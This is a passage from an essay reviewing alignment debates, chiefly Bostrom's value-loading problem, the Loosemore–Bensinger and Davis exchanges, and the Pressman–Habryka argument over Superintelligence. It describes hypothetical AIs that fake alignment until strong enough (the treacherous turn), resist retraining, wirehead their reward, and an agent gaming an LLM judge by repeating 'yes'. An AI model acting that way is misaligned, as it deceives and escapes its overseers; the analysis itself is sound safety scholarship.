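A machine that reliably did this wouldn't put anyone on a drip. But its makers would have to get the concepts of force, choice and objection into its goal before it became powerful. This would be difficult because a clever machine can influence people in many ways that are hard to classify as force. One commenter pointed out that the machine would also have to translate its plans into human concepts. A machine that could do that reliably could probably also learn the human concept of "good", so the proposal already assumes much of what it is meant to provide.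 Loosemore had offered a possible way to solve the problem, but his papers claimed that even the worst-designed logical AI would solve it for itself.

### Whether a bad goal would show itself early

Loosemore returned to his original objection in 2015. He argued that if the AI ignores such a glaring mistake in the case of the drip, it must have done similar things throughout its "childhood" and could never have learned enough to become superintelligent.

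A commenter on Bensinger's essay described a robot that has to fetch a banana as fast as possible while several people guard it. With no resources, the robot talks the guards into handing over the banana, and with some money it buys the banana from them. With a teleporter it goes straight to the banana, and with a plasma cannon it shoots the guards. The robot has the same goal throughout and makes no mistakes, so its early behavior gives little warning of what it will do with the cannon.

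A wrong goal also differs from the other confusions on Loosemore's list because an AI can learn from experience that its beliefs about electric currents are mistaken, but experience won't correct its goals. Another commenter on Bensinger's essay warned that early corrections might make matters worse by giving an AI almost as clever as its makers a reason to hide how its goals differ from theirs.

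Loosemore's point still partly applies to crude goals. A machine whose only goal was pleasure would probably start recommending drugs long before it could force them on anyone, and its makers might well notice. They would be less likely to notice a goal that differed from theirs only in situations that hadn't yet arisen.

Bensinger has the stronger argument on the question that divided him and Loosemore. A machine can, without contradiction, understand what its makers intended and have no motive to do it, and Loosemore never showed otherwise. But Loosemore and some of the commenters were right that whether a machine behaves this way depends on its design. One commenter, who rejected Loosemore's talk of infallibility, thought Bensinger had shown how "a fairly specific architecture" would behave, but not that such behaviour was universal or even likely.

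Loosemore also seems to have guessed better about which machines would succeed. Language models consist of huge numbers of simple elements and contain no explicit list of goals, so they are much closer to swarm relaxation than to his Canonical Logical AI. He predicted that such systems would be "inherently stable", citing the human mind as his main evidence. But Bensinger had written in 2013 that most humans would be unintentionally unfriendly if they had unlimited power.

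## Bostrom's value-loading problem (2014)

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* the year after Bensinger's essay. In chapter 12, "Acquiring values", he argues that confining a superintelligence can only be a temporary measure, so its makers will eventually depend on its motivations. He asks how programmers could give an artificial agent a value that it would pursue "as its final goal", and he calls this the value-loading problem. He assumes that someone has already worked out how to make machines intelligent, because he wants to know what would still be unsolved.

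### Happiness in code

A programmer can't load values by listing how good every possible situation is, because anything much more complicated than noughts and crosses has too many situations to list. Noughts and crosses itself is small enough, with at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions, since each of its nine squares is empty, a nought or a cross. For anything much larger, the programmer has to write a rule, such as a utility function, that lets the AI work out the value of any situation it meets.

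Bostrom imagines a programmer who wants a seed AI to promote happiness. The programmer needs a function that gives each possible world a utility in proportion to the happiness in it. No programming language has a built-in term for happiness, so he has to define it. A philosopher might suggest "enjoyment of the potentialities inherent in our human nature", but then the programmer has to define enjoyment, potentialities and human nature. He can stop only when every term in his definition belongs to the programming language, and ultimately the definition has to be reduced to mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers.

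The function might look like this in outline:

H(w) = Σ h(p, t),

where the sum runs over every person p and every moment t in the world w, and h(p, t) is how happy that person is at that moment. The sum itself takes a few lines of code. But the programmer also has to write code that finds the people in a description of a world, which might list nothing but particles, and code that reads happiness off the state of a brain. Nobody knew how to write either.

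Bostrom thinks people underestimate the difficulty of value loading for the same reason they underestimate the difficulty of vision. Finding the pepper jar in the kitchen feels effortless, but the brain has to reconstruct a scene with depth and objects from the noisy, flat patterns of nerve firings that the eyes send it. Billions of neurons do this whenever we look at something, without our noticing. Our wishes seem simple too, and Bostrom thinks they contain just as much hidden complexity.

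Bostrom concludes that programmers might be able to write out a goal like calculating the digits of pi, if they cared about nothing else, or goals that keep an AI's activities within narrow limits. But for a superintelligence that acts freely in the world, he considers a complete written version of any plausible human value "hopelessly out of reach".

Bostrom qualifies this in an endnote. Programmers in 2014 could already combine libraries (collections of reusable code written by specialists) to make a webcam program that counted different faces. Future programmers will have richer libraries, and Bostrom calls it "perhaps just about conceivable" that these will eventually overcome the difficulty.

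A language model is something like the library Bostrom had in mind. A programmer can give a model a description of a situation and ask how happy the people in it are, without defining happiness. The definition still reduces to numbers in memory, but training set those numbers. So the argument no longer shows that a programmer can't get a usable concept of happiness into a computer. It is a stronger argument against using that concept as a goal, because a machine that searches hard for the highest score may find situations the model gets badly wrong, as happened with the reward models that favoured padded answers.

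### The timing dilemma

Bostrom says that we can't put off the value-loading problem until the AI can easily understand our intentions, for example by waiting for it to learn what happiness is instead of defining happiness ourselves. While the AI is unintelligent, it may be unable to understand or even represent any human value. Once it is superintelligent, it may be able to resist an attempt to change its goals, and the goal-content integrity he described in 2012 would give it a reason to.

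The programmers can escape this dilemma only if the AI can represent happiness well enough before it can defeat them. Suppose, on an invented scale of capability, that it gains the first ability at 40 and the second at 60. Between 40 and 60, the programmers could make the AI's own concept of happiness its goal. If the order were reversed, they would never have that chance. Bostrom says only that the agent "may" be able to resist when it is superintelligent, and he doesn't estimate where either ability begins.

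Language models can already answer ordinary moral questions, and developers still regularly retrain them, so AI has gained some understanding of human values while people can still change the models. It is less clear that this understanding is good enough to serve as a superintelligence's goal.

In *Superintelligence 20*, Katja Grace, who ran the reading group on Bostrom's book, asked why one wouldn't leave the AI switched off until it could represent human values. She answered that it probably has to run for a while and interact with the world to become more knowledgeable, even if that doesn't make it fundamentally smarter.

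That is a good answer if the machine learns by pursuing goals in the world, as a child or an animal does. It is less convincing for a language model, which acquires most of its concepts by predicting text before developers train it to act as an assistant. A system that only predicts the next word is running, but it doesn't obviously have a goal that would give it a reason to resist retraining. Grace's suggestion of getting the knowledge first and adding the goal afterwards therefore looks more practical now than it did in 2015, though developers still have to make the model pursue the values it knows about.

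The claim that the AI would resist also depends on what kind of agent it is. People acquire new values throughout their lives and seldom try to prevent it. Bostrom suggests in an endnote that this is partly because humans aren't well described as calculating utility maximisers. When someone in the reading group asked why an AI should fit that description so much better, one participant answered that people can't easily modify themselves and badly underestimate how much their values will shift. The participant added that an AI humans understood well enough to design would probably have fewer of these limits. This answer is reasonable for an AI that people design piece by piece, but nobody understands a trained network that well.

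### Ways to avoid writing the values out

Bostrom largely gives up on explicit coding and considers other ways of loading values. A method can fail to represent values, if neither the makers nor the machine has an adequate version of them in a form the method can use, or fail to install them, if an adequate version exists but doesn't become what the machine pursues. Bostrom doesn't sort the methods this way, but his objections to each make it fairly clear which failure is its main weakness.

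| Method | Source of the values | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit representation | Programmers write them out | Representing |
| Evolutionary selection | A search through many candidate minds | Representing, in the test that picks the winners |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for behaviour people like | Installing |
| Associative value accretion | Experience, through a built-in mechanism | Installing |
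| Motivational scaffolding | The AI's own concepts, which replace an interim goal | Installing |
| Value learning | The AI's investigation of what its makers pointed to | Representing the thing pointed to, and installing that reference early |

Bostrom considers loading values through evolution, which has produced creatures with human values at least once. An evolutionary program randomly changes a population of candidates, scores the results, and discards those that do badly. The winner may be a mind that satisfies the scoring rule without being what anyone wanted. Bostrom says the programmers could avoid this if they could write a rule that captured everything they cared about, but then they would already have what they were looking for. He also objects on moral grounds, because the discarded candidates might be able to suffer, and natural evolution involves an appalling amount of suffering.

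Reinforcement learning lets people reward behaviour they like without explaining what they like about it, so it seems to avoid the need for such a rule. A program can learn backgammon this way, gradually improving its estimates of how good each position is. Bostrom accepts that this is a kind of learning about value, but the program learns only which positions lead to reward. Its final goal of getting more reward stays the same. A machine could likewise learn its trainers' values in great detail and use that knowledge only as a means to more reward.

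Such a machine might realise that it could control its own reward signal, a failure known as wireheading. Its makers can keep a weak machine away from the signal, but a strong one would have an incentive to remove their control over it. Splitting the machine in two, with one part choosing actions and another scoring them, doesn't solve the problem, because the part that acts can raise its scores by altering the part that scores it. Bostrom compares this to a dictator dissolving parliament.

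Bostrom's warning covers only agents whose final goal is reward. He notes that the computer scientist Richard Sutton defines reinforcement learning by the problem it solves, so an agent that does well on such problems might have a quite different final goal. This qualification has since become important because developers use rewards to train language models, and that alone doesn't show that a finished model pursues reward.

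Bostrom introduces associative value accretion by describing how people acquire values. In his simplified account, we begin life with a few basic preferences, such as a dislike of pain, and with dispositions to acquire more. For example, someone may come to love another person and care about her well-being. Our DNA builds a brain that learns the concepts of a person and of well-being within a few years, though the DNA itself doesn't contain them. It must also provide some mechanism that attaches value to those concepts and not to others the child learns, such as flowerpot or corkscrew. Newly hatched chicks of some species have a simple version of this mechanism, which makes them want to stay close to a suitable moving object that they see on their first day.

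An AI built this way could learn the concept of well-being while learning about the world, so the programmers wouldn't have to define it. They would still have to build the mechanism that leads the AI to value well-being. Evolution took a very long time to produce the human mechanism and probably fitted it closely to human brains, and a rough copy might attach value to the wrong things. The AI might also switch the mechanism off to protect its existing goals. Bostrom points out that this would be welcome if the AI had already acquired the right values and no wrong ones.

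Motivational scaffolding uses the interval in which an AI understands human values but can't yet defeat its makers. Programmers give the seed AI a simple interim goal and let it learn. When it has good enough concepts, they replace the interim goal with one stated in terms of those concepts. The AI has a reason to resist the replacement, because until then the interim goal is its final goal. Bostrom suggests limiting the AI's ability to strategise and scheme while letting its other abilities grow, or including in the interim goal that it should welcome changes from its programmers.

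Even if an AI were willing to have its goals changed, changing them could be hard. A seed AI is something like a blank slate, but by the time an AI reached human level, its internal structure might be so complicated that nobody could find its concept of happiness or connect a goal to it. Bostrom suggests giving the AI an interim goal of developing a structure that people can understand, though he doesn't know how easy that would be. He thinks scaffolding might be very promising, but warns against using it as an excuse to leave the safety work until human-level AI arrives.

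Of the methods on his list, scaffolding is probably the closest to how developers train language models, which first learn concepts from text and are then trained further to behave well. So Bostrom did consider an AI that understood human values while people could still correct it. He doubted that installing the final goals in such an AI would be much easier than in a more primitive one. His worries were resistance and opacity, which are both problems with installing goals.

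He also discusses emulations, which are digital copies of human brains. An emulation starts out with a person's values already in place, so the difficulty is instead keeping them intact as it becomes more intelligent. One of his suggestions is to enhance a few emulations at a time while unenhanced colleagues watch for signs of corruption.

### Value learning

To introduce value learning, Bostrom imagines that somebody writes down a set of values, seals the paper in an envelope, and gives an AI the goal of realising whatever values the paper describes. The AI doesn't know what the values are, but it can make informed guesses from what it knows about people. For example, the values are much more likely to include minimising injustice than covering every lake with plastic shopping bags. As the AI learns more, its beliefs about its goal change, but the goal stays the same. It therefore has no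 reason to resist learning what its makers want, whereas an AI with a scaffold goal might resist.

The reading group's next post, *Superintelligence 21*, explains how value learning differs from reinforcement learning. Suppose an owner keeps telling her AI which of its actions are friendly. A reinforcement learner might come to value hearing the word "friendly", which would give it a reason to trick her into saying it. A value learner treats the word as evidence about something it values but can't observe directly, so it would gain nothing by tricking her, because that would make the evidence less reliable.

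One commenter objected that torturing the owner until she says "friendly" fits the training examples just as well as being friendly does. The reply was that this depends on what the AI believes about causes. If it believes that she says "friendly" because an action is friendly, then forcing her to say it doesn't make the action friendly. The commenter countered that her saying the word literally causes something to be a positive example. The reply was that it makes something a training example, but not an instance of what the AI is trying to identify.

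The reply correctly describes how a value learner would reason. But the commenter was right that the examples alone don't make a machine treat the word as evidence, so somebody has to build that assumption in.

Bostrom writes the approach as a formula that he adapts from work by Daniel Dewey. An ideal reinforcement learner would choose the action with the highest expected total of future rewards. Bostrom replaces the rewards with a utility function that scores whole possible worlds, so the AI gains nothing just from increasing a signal. But this requires somebody to define the utility function, which is what defeated the programmer who wanted happiness. Bostrom therefore lets the AI be uncertain about which utility function is right:

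y* = argmax_y Σ_w P(w | E, y) × [ Σ_U U(w) × P(V(U) | w) ].

The symbols have these meanings:

- y is an action the AI could take, and y* is the one it chooses because it makes the total highest.
- w is a possible world, and Σ_w adds up over all of them.
- E is all the AI's evidence, so P(w | E, y) is the probability that w is the actual world if the AI takes action y.
- U is a candidate utility function, and U(w) is the score it gives to w.
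- V is the value criterion, the test that the right utility function has to pass. V(U) is the statement that U passes it, and P(V(U) | w) is the probability that this statement is true if w is the actual world.

In the envelope case, V(U) is the statement that U is the function described on the paper.

Suppose the AI thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the paper asks it to minimise unnecessary suffering and a 30 per cent chance that it asks for the highest possible returns to shareholders. It can act on either guess at once, or spend some time finding out what the paper says. These are invented scores for what each action would achieve:

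| Action | Score if the paper says suffering | Score if the paper says returns | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relieve suffering at once | 100 | 20 | 76 |
| Raise returns at once | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Read the paper, then act | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Each action leads to one of two worlds, depending on what is written on the paper. In a world where the paper has "suffering" written on it, P(V(U) | w) is 1 for the suffering function and 0 for the returns function, so only the suffering score counts. The expected score for relieving suffering at once is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76. Reading the paper first lowers the score by 5 points because of the delay, but the AI then scores 95 in either world, so it reads the paper first.

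Bostrom expects a value learner to want to learn what its goal is. As long as it thought human welfare was likely to be part of that goal, it would avoid doing anything that permanently ruled out human welfare.

### What the programmers still have to specify

The formula works only as well as the criterion V. Suppose the programmers define V as a test of whether a function matches what is written on the paper, but don't specify when. The AI could then replace the message with a request that every whole number have a larger one, which is already true. In the resulting world, the new function passes the test and is fully satisfied, so overwriting the paper scores 100, more than reading it would. If V refers to the paper as it was when the AI started, overwriting it scores 0, because the AI has reduced no suffering and raised no returns.

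The programmers have to refer to the paper containing our values as it is at a particular time, which means defining time. Bostrom warns that if they define it by the movements of a clock, the AI might try to change the time by moving the hands. He also points out that in reality no paper would contain our values. The AI would have to infer them from something like human brains, and the programmers would have to tell it how to find brains and what to look for in them.

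The programmers also have to choose the candidate utility functions. Someone in the reading group asked why we should expect the collection to include an adequate one. If it doesn't, the AI can't learn the right function, however much evidence it sees. Bostrom adds in an endnote that the AI has to be able to compare and average the scores of different functions, which is a problem in itself. In the envelope example, suppose the programmers had measured returns in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, multiplying every returns score by 1,000. Raising returns immediately would then score 0.3 × 100,000 = 30,000, while reading the paper first would score 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 95,000, or about 28,567. The AI would raise returns without reading the paper, even though it thought the paper probably said something else.

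The remaining symbols cause difficulties too. The AI has to consider a wide enough range of possible worlds. If nineteenth-century scientists had drawn up the list, Bostrom writes, they would probably have left out worlds with curved space-time, and we may be missing something equally important. The programmers also have to decide what counts as an action. If every internal step in evaluating an action counted as an action itself, the AI would have to evaluate that step first and would never get started. Finally, the AI's beliefs might be accurate enough to make it powerful but not for it to think correctly about moral questions.

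Bostrom describes some attempts to define V without writing out human values. In an early proposal by Yudkowsky, the AI's goal is a property called F. At first, the AI knows little more than that its programmers are probably trying to tell it about F when they talk about friendliness. The programmers could give it starting assumptions, such as that misleading them is unfriendly. The AI would treat these as probable, not certain, so it could correct the programmers' errors, from typing mistakes to deep misunderstandings of friendliness.

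Bostrom calls another idea the "Hail Mary": have the AI do what it thinks superintelligences elsewhere in the universe would want, in the hope that some of them share our values. The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested defining the right utility function as whatever a particular person would choose if she could use a computer with unlimited power to think it over. Without running a copy of her brain, the programmers could record a great deal of her behaviour and define her mathematically as the simplest model that fits the recordings, even though no one could compute that model.

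Bostrom calls the Hail Mary and Christiano's idea "half-baked". But in each of these proposals, the programmers only have to write a pointer, which could be far shorter than a full description of our values. They still have to make sure it points to the right thing.

Bostrom then considers what could go wrong even if the paper described all the correct values and the AI's goal referred to it. The AI might not interpret the description as intended, which could lead to what he calls perverse instantiation. He says the main difficulty is making sure the AI is "motivated to pursue the described values in the way we intended", rather than making sure it understands us. A superintelligence should easily come to understand human intentions, but it could still be indifferent to them.

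This passage is strong evidence that Bostrom didn't expect a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values. But it doesn't show that he thought specifying those values would be easy, because he is discussing a case in which someone has already written them down correctly, and earlier in the chapter he called writing them out in code hopeless.

Bostrom adds that it would ideally be safer to install the right motivation before the AI can fully represent human concepts. Some part of its design would have to hold its final value from the start and survive every later change in how the AI represents the world. For example, a programmer might tie the goal to an early, crude idea of a person, and the AI might later find that nothing exactly matches it. The AI would then have to work out what the original idea was meant to refer to, in a way its makers would have welcomed.

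Bostrom considered value learning a research programme, not a technique ready to use. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares examined the version that learns from labelled examples. In an essay for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky called the value-loading problem "extremely unsolved". He added that nobody could test a solution because AI at the time wasn't clever enough to show most of the difficulties he foresaw.

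### Davis's objection

Bostrom assumes that people will work out how to make machines intelligent, but argues that giving them human values will be very hard. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, finds this combination implausible. Bostrom's argument about memory registers reminds him of objections to artificial intelligence from the 1960s, when people asked how a machine that could only manipulate registers could produce something as complicated as intelligence. If machines do become intelligent, somebody will have worked out how to produce vision, a central problem in AI, by manipulating registers, so Bostrom can't use the same difficulty to show that ethics is especially hard.

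Davis thinks that understanding present-day ethics is "one of the easier problems facing AI". A machine needs that understanding to follow a story and to manipulate people. Davis sees no great technical difficulty in then getting it to obey our morality.

Davis offers his proposal about admirable dead people only as a minimum standard, which would stop an AI from exterminating or enslaving us. He doesn't want an AI to look for a better morality than ours, because it might decide, like the King of Brobdingnag in *Gulliver's Travels*, that human beings are odious vermin. It might even be right by the standards of some ultimate moral theory. He would feel safer with an AI guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700. A participant in the reading group disagreed, expecting an advanced civilisation to face so many new moral questions that, under such an AI, it would lose most of the possible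 benefits and might well become hellish.

Bensinger replied to Davis in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (February 2015), arguing that people needn't solve every problem in AI before they build a generally intelligent machine. They could build a blind one, for example, and ask it to solve vision. It is easy to check whether a program is getting better at visual puzzles, but much harder to check its progress in ethics, because people disagree about the answers. And a machine that is bad at ethics may be just as powerful as one that is good at it. So even if ethics were easier than vision, people might build a self-improving AI without solving ethics, and they couldn't safely leave that problem to the AI.

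Bensinger also repeated his answer to Loosemore, that an AI could understand human morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without coming to share them. But this doesn't quite answer Davis's argument. Davis claimed only that the AI's makers could use its understanding, not that understanding would make the AI good by itself.

A better reply in the same post concerns how programmers would use the idea. Suppose they want the AI to do what Gandhi would want. If they write this goal before building the seed AI, they have to define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code themselves, and they may get it wrong. If they wait and ask the AI to work out the definitions, they must already have given it enough safeguards to know that its answer is honest. Bensinger thought nobody knew how to begin this process with any confidence. He did find the idea of using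 dead people's preferences interesting, and noted that Bostrom had similarly recommended that the AI's goal refer to an object at a particular time.

Davis seems to have been right about the registers. Language models learned to answer ordinary moral questions well without anyone defining moral terms in code, and did so before any machine could overpower humanity. Bensinger had a point that a machine might become good at programming without understanding ethics, but in practice the same models learned about both from human writing. The makers of a self-improving AI may well be able to use a machine that understands ethics.

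But Davis assumes that the AI will follow its instruction, without explaining how it comes to do so. For his proposal to work, someone must already have built an AI whose goal is to follow instructions in the sense its makers intended. So the proposal makes values much easier to represent, but installing them remains almost as hard as before.

### Three problems under one name

A participant in *Superintelligence 20* asked which of three tasks "value loading" covered. Someone replied that working out what we want was the value problem, writing it down formally was the formalisation problem, and only the third task, making those values the AI's motivation, was the value-loading problem.

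Someone then asked whether loading values was really an alternative to formalising them directly. The reply was that working out our values and writing them down formally is only one way to give an AI those values. Most people didn't seem to expect that approach to work, so they had proposed having the AI do part of the work. Motivational scaffolding, for instance, sounded like a way to get the AI to do the formalising.

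In chapter 12, Bostrom deals with both formalisation and motivation. Unlike the participant, he doesn't reserve the name "value-loading problem" for motivation. He leaves the value problem, the question of what we would want a superintelligence to want, for the next chapter. There he suggests letting the AI do much of the work of answering it, since our moral beliefs are probably wrong in ways we can't see.

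Bostrom's opening definition, making an agent pursue a value as its final goal, fits the participant's narrow use. But when he considers evolution, he describes writing a formal test that captures all of our goals and says that this "is precisely the value-loading problem". He says much the same about the difficulty of defining the utility function U. For the programmer who wants happiness, specifying the goal and making the AI pursue it are almost the same task, because the AI will pursue whatever function the programmer writes. The tasks are separate in scaffolding, where the AI may already have a good concept of happiness and the programmers still have to make it the goal.

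## Bostrom's statement that the AI may understand what was meant

In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, four chapters before he turns to value loading, Bostrom imagines a reader who objects that a superintelligent AI would know what its programmers meant. He replies that it may well know. This seems to show that he did not expect a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values. But in November 2025 John David Pressman, in *Varieties of doom*, quoted the reply as evidence that Bostrom had been too pessimistic about what AI would understand, and a long argument followed.

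### From smiles to a loop of bliss

In Chapter 8, Bostrom considers whether doom is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. He focuses on malignant failures, which wipe out humanity and so leave nobody to try again. Grace (2014) noted for the reading group, in *Superintelligence 12*, that a project must get a great deal right before it can fail this way. Most projects that go wrong produce a machine that doesn't do much.

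One kind of malignant failure is perverse instantiation, in which the AI satisfies its final goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who defined it. Bostrom's first example is the goal "Make us smile". A superintelligence could achieve this by paralysing everyone's facial muscles into a permanent beaming smile. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with the muscles directly, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them.

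Bostrom then considers the goal "Make us happy", which refers to the feeling itself instead of its outward signs. In his example, the AI achieves this goal by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains.

Even the electrodes are an inefficient way to produce as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would more plausibly copy our minds into a computer and give them the digital equivalent of a drug. It could then record one minute of ecstasy and replay it forever on fast machines. Suppose an ordinary good life contains perhaps 3 units of pleasure a minute, or 4,320 a day, and a person with electrodes feels 10 units a minute, or 14,400 a day. A digital copy of that person running a thousand times as fast would feel 14.4 million units a day.

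Bostrom says the AI would choose the loop only if the digital minds count as "us". If they don't, it would have to work with our biological brains. He offers these cases only as illustrations, because a superintelligence might find a method that satisfies the goal better than anything he could think of.

Bostrom imagines a reader objecting that a superintelligence must understand we obviously didn't want to become a recording of one minute of drugged experience. He replies, "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." But he argues that the AI's final goal is our happiness and not the programmers' intentions, so it will care about those intentions only instrumentally.

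### Caring about the intention instrumentally

An agent values something instrumentally if it wants that thing only as a means to something else. A burglar may study a family's routine and know it better than the neighbours do, but he will lose interest if he finds an easier house. In Bostrom's example, the AI finds out what the programmers meant so that it can pretend to care about it. While they believe it cares, they are less likely to shut the AI down or change its goal. The AI keeps pretending until it is too strong for them to stop. Bostrom calls this pattern the treacherous turn earlier in the chapter.

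Pretending is worthwhile even for an AI that wants to start the loop as soon as possible. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding if it acts today, while its makers can probably still stop it, and a 90 per cent chance if it behaves well for ten years first. The loop could run for billions of years, so waiting ten years loses almost none of the pleasure and multiplies the expected amount by about 18. An AI that really wanted to do what its makers meant might behave in exactly the same way during those ten years, so its makers could not tell from its behaviour which AI they had built.

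This goes further than Bensinger's genie, which knows what its makers wanted but doesn't care. Bostrom's AI can use that knowledge to deceive people, so in this example, understanding people better makes the AI more dangerous if its goal is wrong.

### What the example takes for granted

Just before the example, Bostrom says that defining happiness for a seed AI is difficult, and he sets the problem aside until chapter 12. He asks us to suppose that the programmers have somehow given the AI the goal of making us happy. The example therefore covers only what happens once the AI has a goal. It isn't evidence about how hard it was to give the AI that goal, or about whether the AI understood anything at the time.

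Bostrom also uses "happiness" here in the narrow sense of a pleasant state of mind. The minds in the loop are extremely happy in that sense, so the loop achieves what the programmers asked for. They asked for the wrong thing, as Hibbard did in Yudkowsky's story of the copied faces.

In a different case, from chapter 9, the definition itself may be wrong. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to maximize pleasure and minimize pain, and which builds euphoric digital minds. To save computing power, it leaves out everything its definition of pleasure doesn't require, starting with memory, perception and language. It may also simulate the remaining circuits more coarsely, replace repeated calculations with a lookup table, or have many minds share most of their machinery. These shortcuts produce more pleasure from the same resources if the definition is right. But if it is slightly wrong, one of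 them may remove whatever makes the pleasure felt, and the AI then fills the universe with calculations that nobody experiences.

A more accurate concept of pleasure would prevent the disaster in chapter 9 but not the loop in chapter 8. To prevent the loop, the programmers would need a goal closer to what people usually mean by a happy life, which involves other people and experiences that change from one minute to the next. Chapter 9 is the only one of the two in which the AI's concept fails to match what its programmers were trying to name, though both disasters can look like the result of a crude idea of happiness and Pressman treats them together.

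### Pressman and Habryka

*Varieties of doom* is mostly about the different outcomes that people lump together when they estimate the probability of "doom" from AI. Near the end, Pressman lists ways in which events have undermined the worldview in Yudkowsky's writing. One, Pressman claims, is that AIs will probably understand what we mean by our goals before they are superintelligent, contrary to what Bostrom thought. Pressman quotes the reply to the protesting reader to show Bostrom's view.

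Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected in the comments that the quotation is the opposite of what the point requires, since Bostrom was plainly saying that the AI has a decent chance of understanding us. Habryka asked whether Pressman had misread the passage or made a typo. Pressman later posted answers from two language models, Claude and Gemini 3, that agreed with Habryka, and took this to mean that Habryka and the models shared a flawed way of reading.

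Habryka is right about the sentence, since the quotation alone gives no reason to think that Bostrom doubted the AI's understanding. Pressman's first explanation was that understanding comes too late in Bostrom's account, because the AI is already *incorrigible* (it resists correction) by the time it can follow a description of its goal. Habryka answered that the item in the list doesn't mention corrigibility.

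The disagreement was partly over the word "understand", which Pressman applies to the whole process of building an AI. In his view, if people ask for one thing and the process produces a machine that wants something absurd, the process has misunderstood them, even if the machine later works out what they meant. A commenter replied that this is like saying a computer misunderstands a programmer who makes a syntax error. Pressman thought that comparison suited a compiler, a program that translates code mechanically, but not a mind that understands ordinary language. The commenter pointed out that no such mind exists when training begins, which is different from having an AI that misunderstands us.

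What Pressman calls misunderstanding is a failure to specify the right goal, and his claim is easier to assess in those terms.

The most useful suggestion in the thread came from a commenter, who proposed considering the AI at two points in time. Bostrom's first sentence is about the finished superintelligence, which understands what we meant. His second sentence, about its final goal, implies that something went wrong much earlier, when the AI was an "embryo" that couldn't grasp what the programmers were trying to give it. Bostrom can therefore say without contradiction that the finished AI understands what we meant, even though the embryo did not.

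Pressman accepted this account but saw that it left a gap. An AI somewhere between the embryo and the superintelligence might understand us and still accept a new goal. He thought that Bostrom had implicitly ruled this out, and he set out his reasons in thirteen steps. They come down to these:

1. In Bostrom's account, programmers by default give the AI a wrong goal, because they have to define something like happiness in ordinary program code.
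2. A superintelligence would eventually have a correct representation of happiness.
3. If such a representation had existed while the AI was still corrigible, the programmers would have used it as the goal, and the goal wouldn't have been wrong.
4. So Bostrom didn't expect one to exist until the AI was beyond correction.

Pressman thinks language models have refuted the conclusion, because they contain good representations of happiness that developers can use to specify a goal long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

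Chapters 9 and 12 strongly support the first premise, since they repeatedly discuss how hard it is to put happiness into code. Pressman also points out that Bostrom expected AI to improve itself quickly past the human level. If so, there might never be a series of working, weaker AIs from which people could take a concept. Another commenter added that developers today train a model of the world first and shape its behaviour much later, as a "thin patch" on top. Bostrom's order is nearly the reverse, with programmers writing the goal before the AI has learned much.

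### Whether the programmers could use it

The third premise is much weaker, because a representation can exist without being in a form that anyone can use. One commenter objected that human brains have always contained a good representation of happiness, and programmers still couldn't make it a machine's goal.

Bostrom made a similar point when he worried that motivational scaffolding might fail because nobody could find the right concept inside the AI. Pressman acknowledged in the thread that something like this might be in the book, but said he wasn't going to reread the whole thing. He thought it would in any case be a side issue compared with the problem of getting a representation at all.

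The chapter 8 passage also counts against the conclusion. In the lines after those Pressman quoted, the AI finds out what the programmers meant while they could still shut it down or change its goal, which is why it pretends. So Bostrom describes a machine that understands its makers before it can defeat them. Pressman could answer that a machine set on deceiving its makers is already incorrigible, however weak it is. That would be a fair answer, but it changes what the difficulty is. The programmers have a machine that contains the right representation and is weak enough to switch off, but they have no way to access what it knows and may not realise that they need one.

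The premise might still be true of real machines, whatever Bostrom thought. Programmers could try to find a network's concept of happiness and attach a goal to it. A commenter doubted that anyone could do this yet, since researchers can see which parts of a network become active during some behaviour but are far from extracting an exact concept.

A simpler way to use the concept is to ask the model questions. Developers already do this in constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic in which a language model judges answers against a list of written principles, and developers use its judgements to train a model. Pressman writes that this method was what first made him doubt that early general AIs would be paperclip maximisers. This addresses at least part of the commenter's objection, because developers can use the concept without locating it.

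So programmers who have a usable representation do tend to use it, as the premise claims, but that doesn't guarantee the AI ends up with the right goal. The judge may be reliable about ordinary answers but unreliable about the strange ones that training produces. The model in training may also come to pursue something other than the judge's approval or what the judge approves of.

Pressman encountered the first of these problems in an experimental project, where he trained an agent by reinforcement learning and had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about its output. One trick the agent could learn was to write "yes" again and again, which led the model to answer yes to any question. At first, the agent repeated the word only occasionally. Pressman found that suppressing the habit at that stage can sometimes stop the full trick from developing. He compares this to a baby gate. A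 clever enough planner will eventually notice that cheating is the easiest way to get its reward, and then it will cheat.

He expects the same trouble from any AI that searches very hard for outcomes that match a representation of its goal. He therefore wants developers to measure how much optimisation a representation can withstand, so that they can stop before it fails, improve it, and continue. When he wrote the essay, he knew of no plausible and widely publicised plan for doing all this.

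Pressman claims that the problem used to be one nobody could solve even in principle, and that it has become "merely tricky". He is not claiming that language models are safe. When a commenter took him to mean that training on crude goals would now just work, he replied that he doesn't believe in "alignment by default" and often argues against it. He wrote that simple reinforcement learning against a language model's judgements will "definitely" give bad results.

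Pressman's disagreement with Bostrom is fairly narrow. Both think a machine can understand happiness and still pursue something terrible. Pressman thinks the central obstacle in *Superintelligence* was getting any decent representation of happiness into a computer, and that this obstacle has largely gone. That description of the obstacle is right about what Bostrom says on explicit coding, but less accurate about the book as a whole, because several of the other methods he discusses let the machine form the concept for itself, and he still expected trouble in making that concept the goal.

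One of Pressman's critics said that an AI's early understanding of our values wouldn't contradict Bostrom unless training the AI also made it care about them. That is the right test for the chapter 8 passage, which would still be true if every chatbot understood happiness perfectly. But it is too strict for the claim that programmers had no way to get a human notion of happiness into a computer, because early understanding alone counts against that claim.

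Pressman eventually rewrote the disputed item to say that good, nuanced representations of concepts like happiness can be available when training starts, so a superintelligent or otherwise incorrigible AI won't be the first machine to have them. This claim is much clearer and doesn't depend on an unusual sense of "understand". Habryka said he could now see the outline of an argument, but would need a long time to check it against what Bostrom wrote.

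### The same step in 2020

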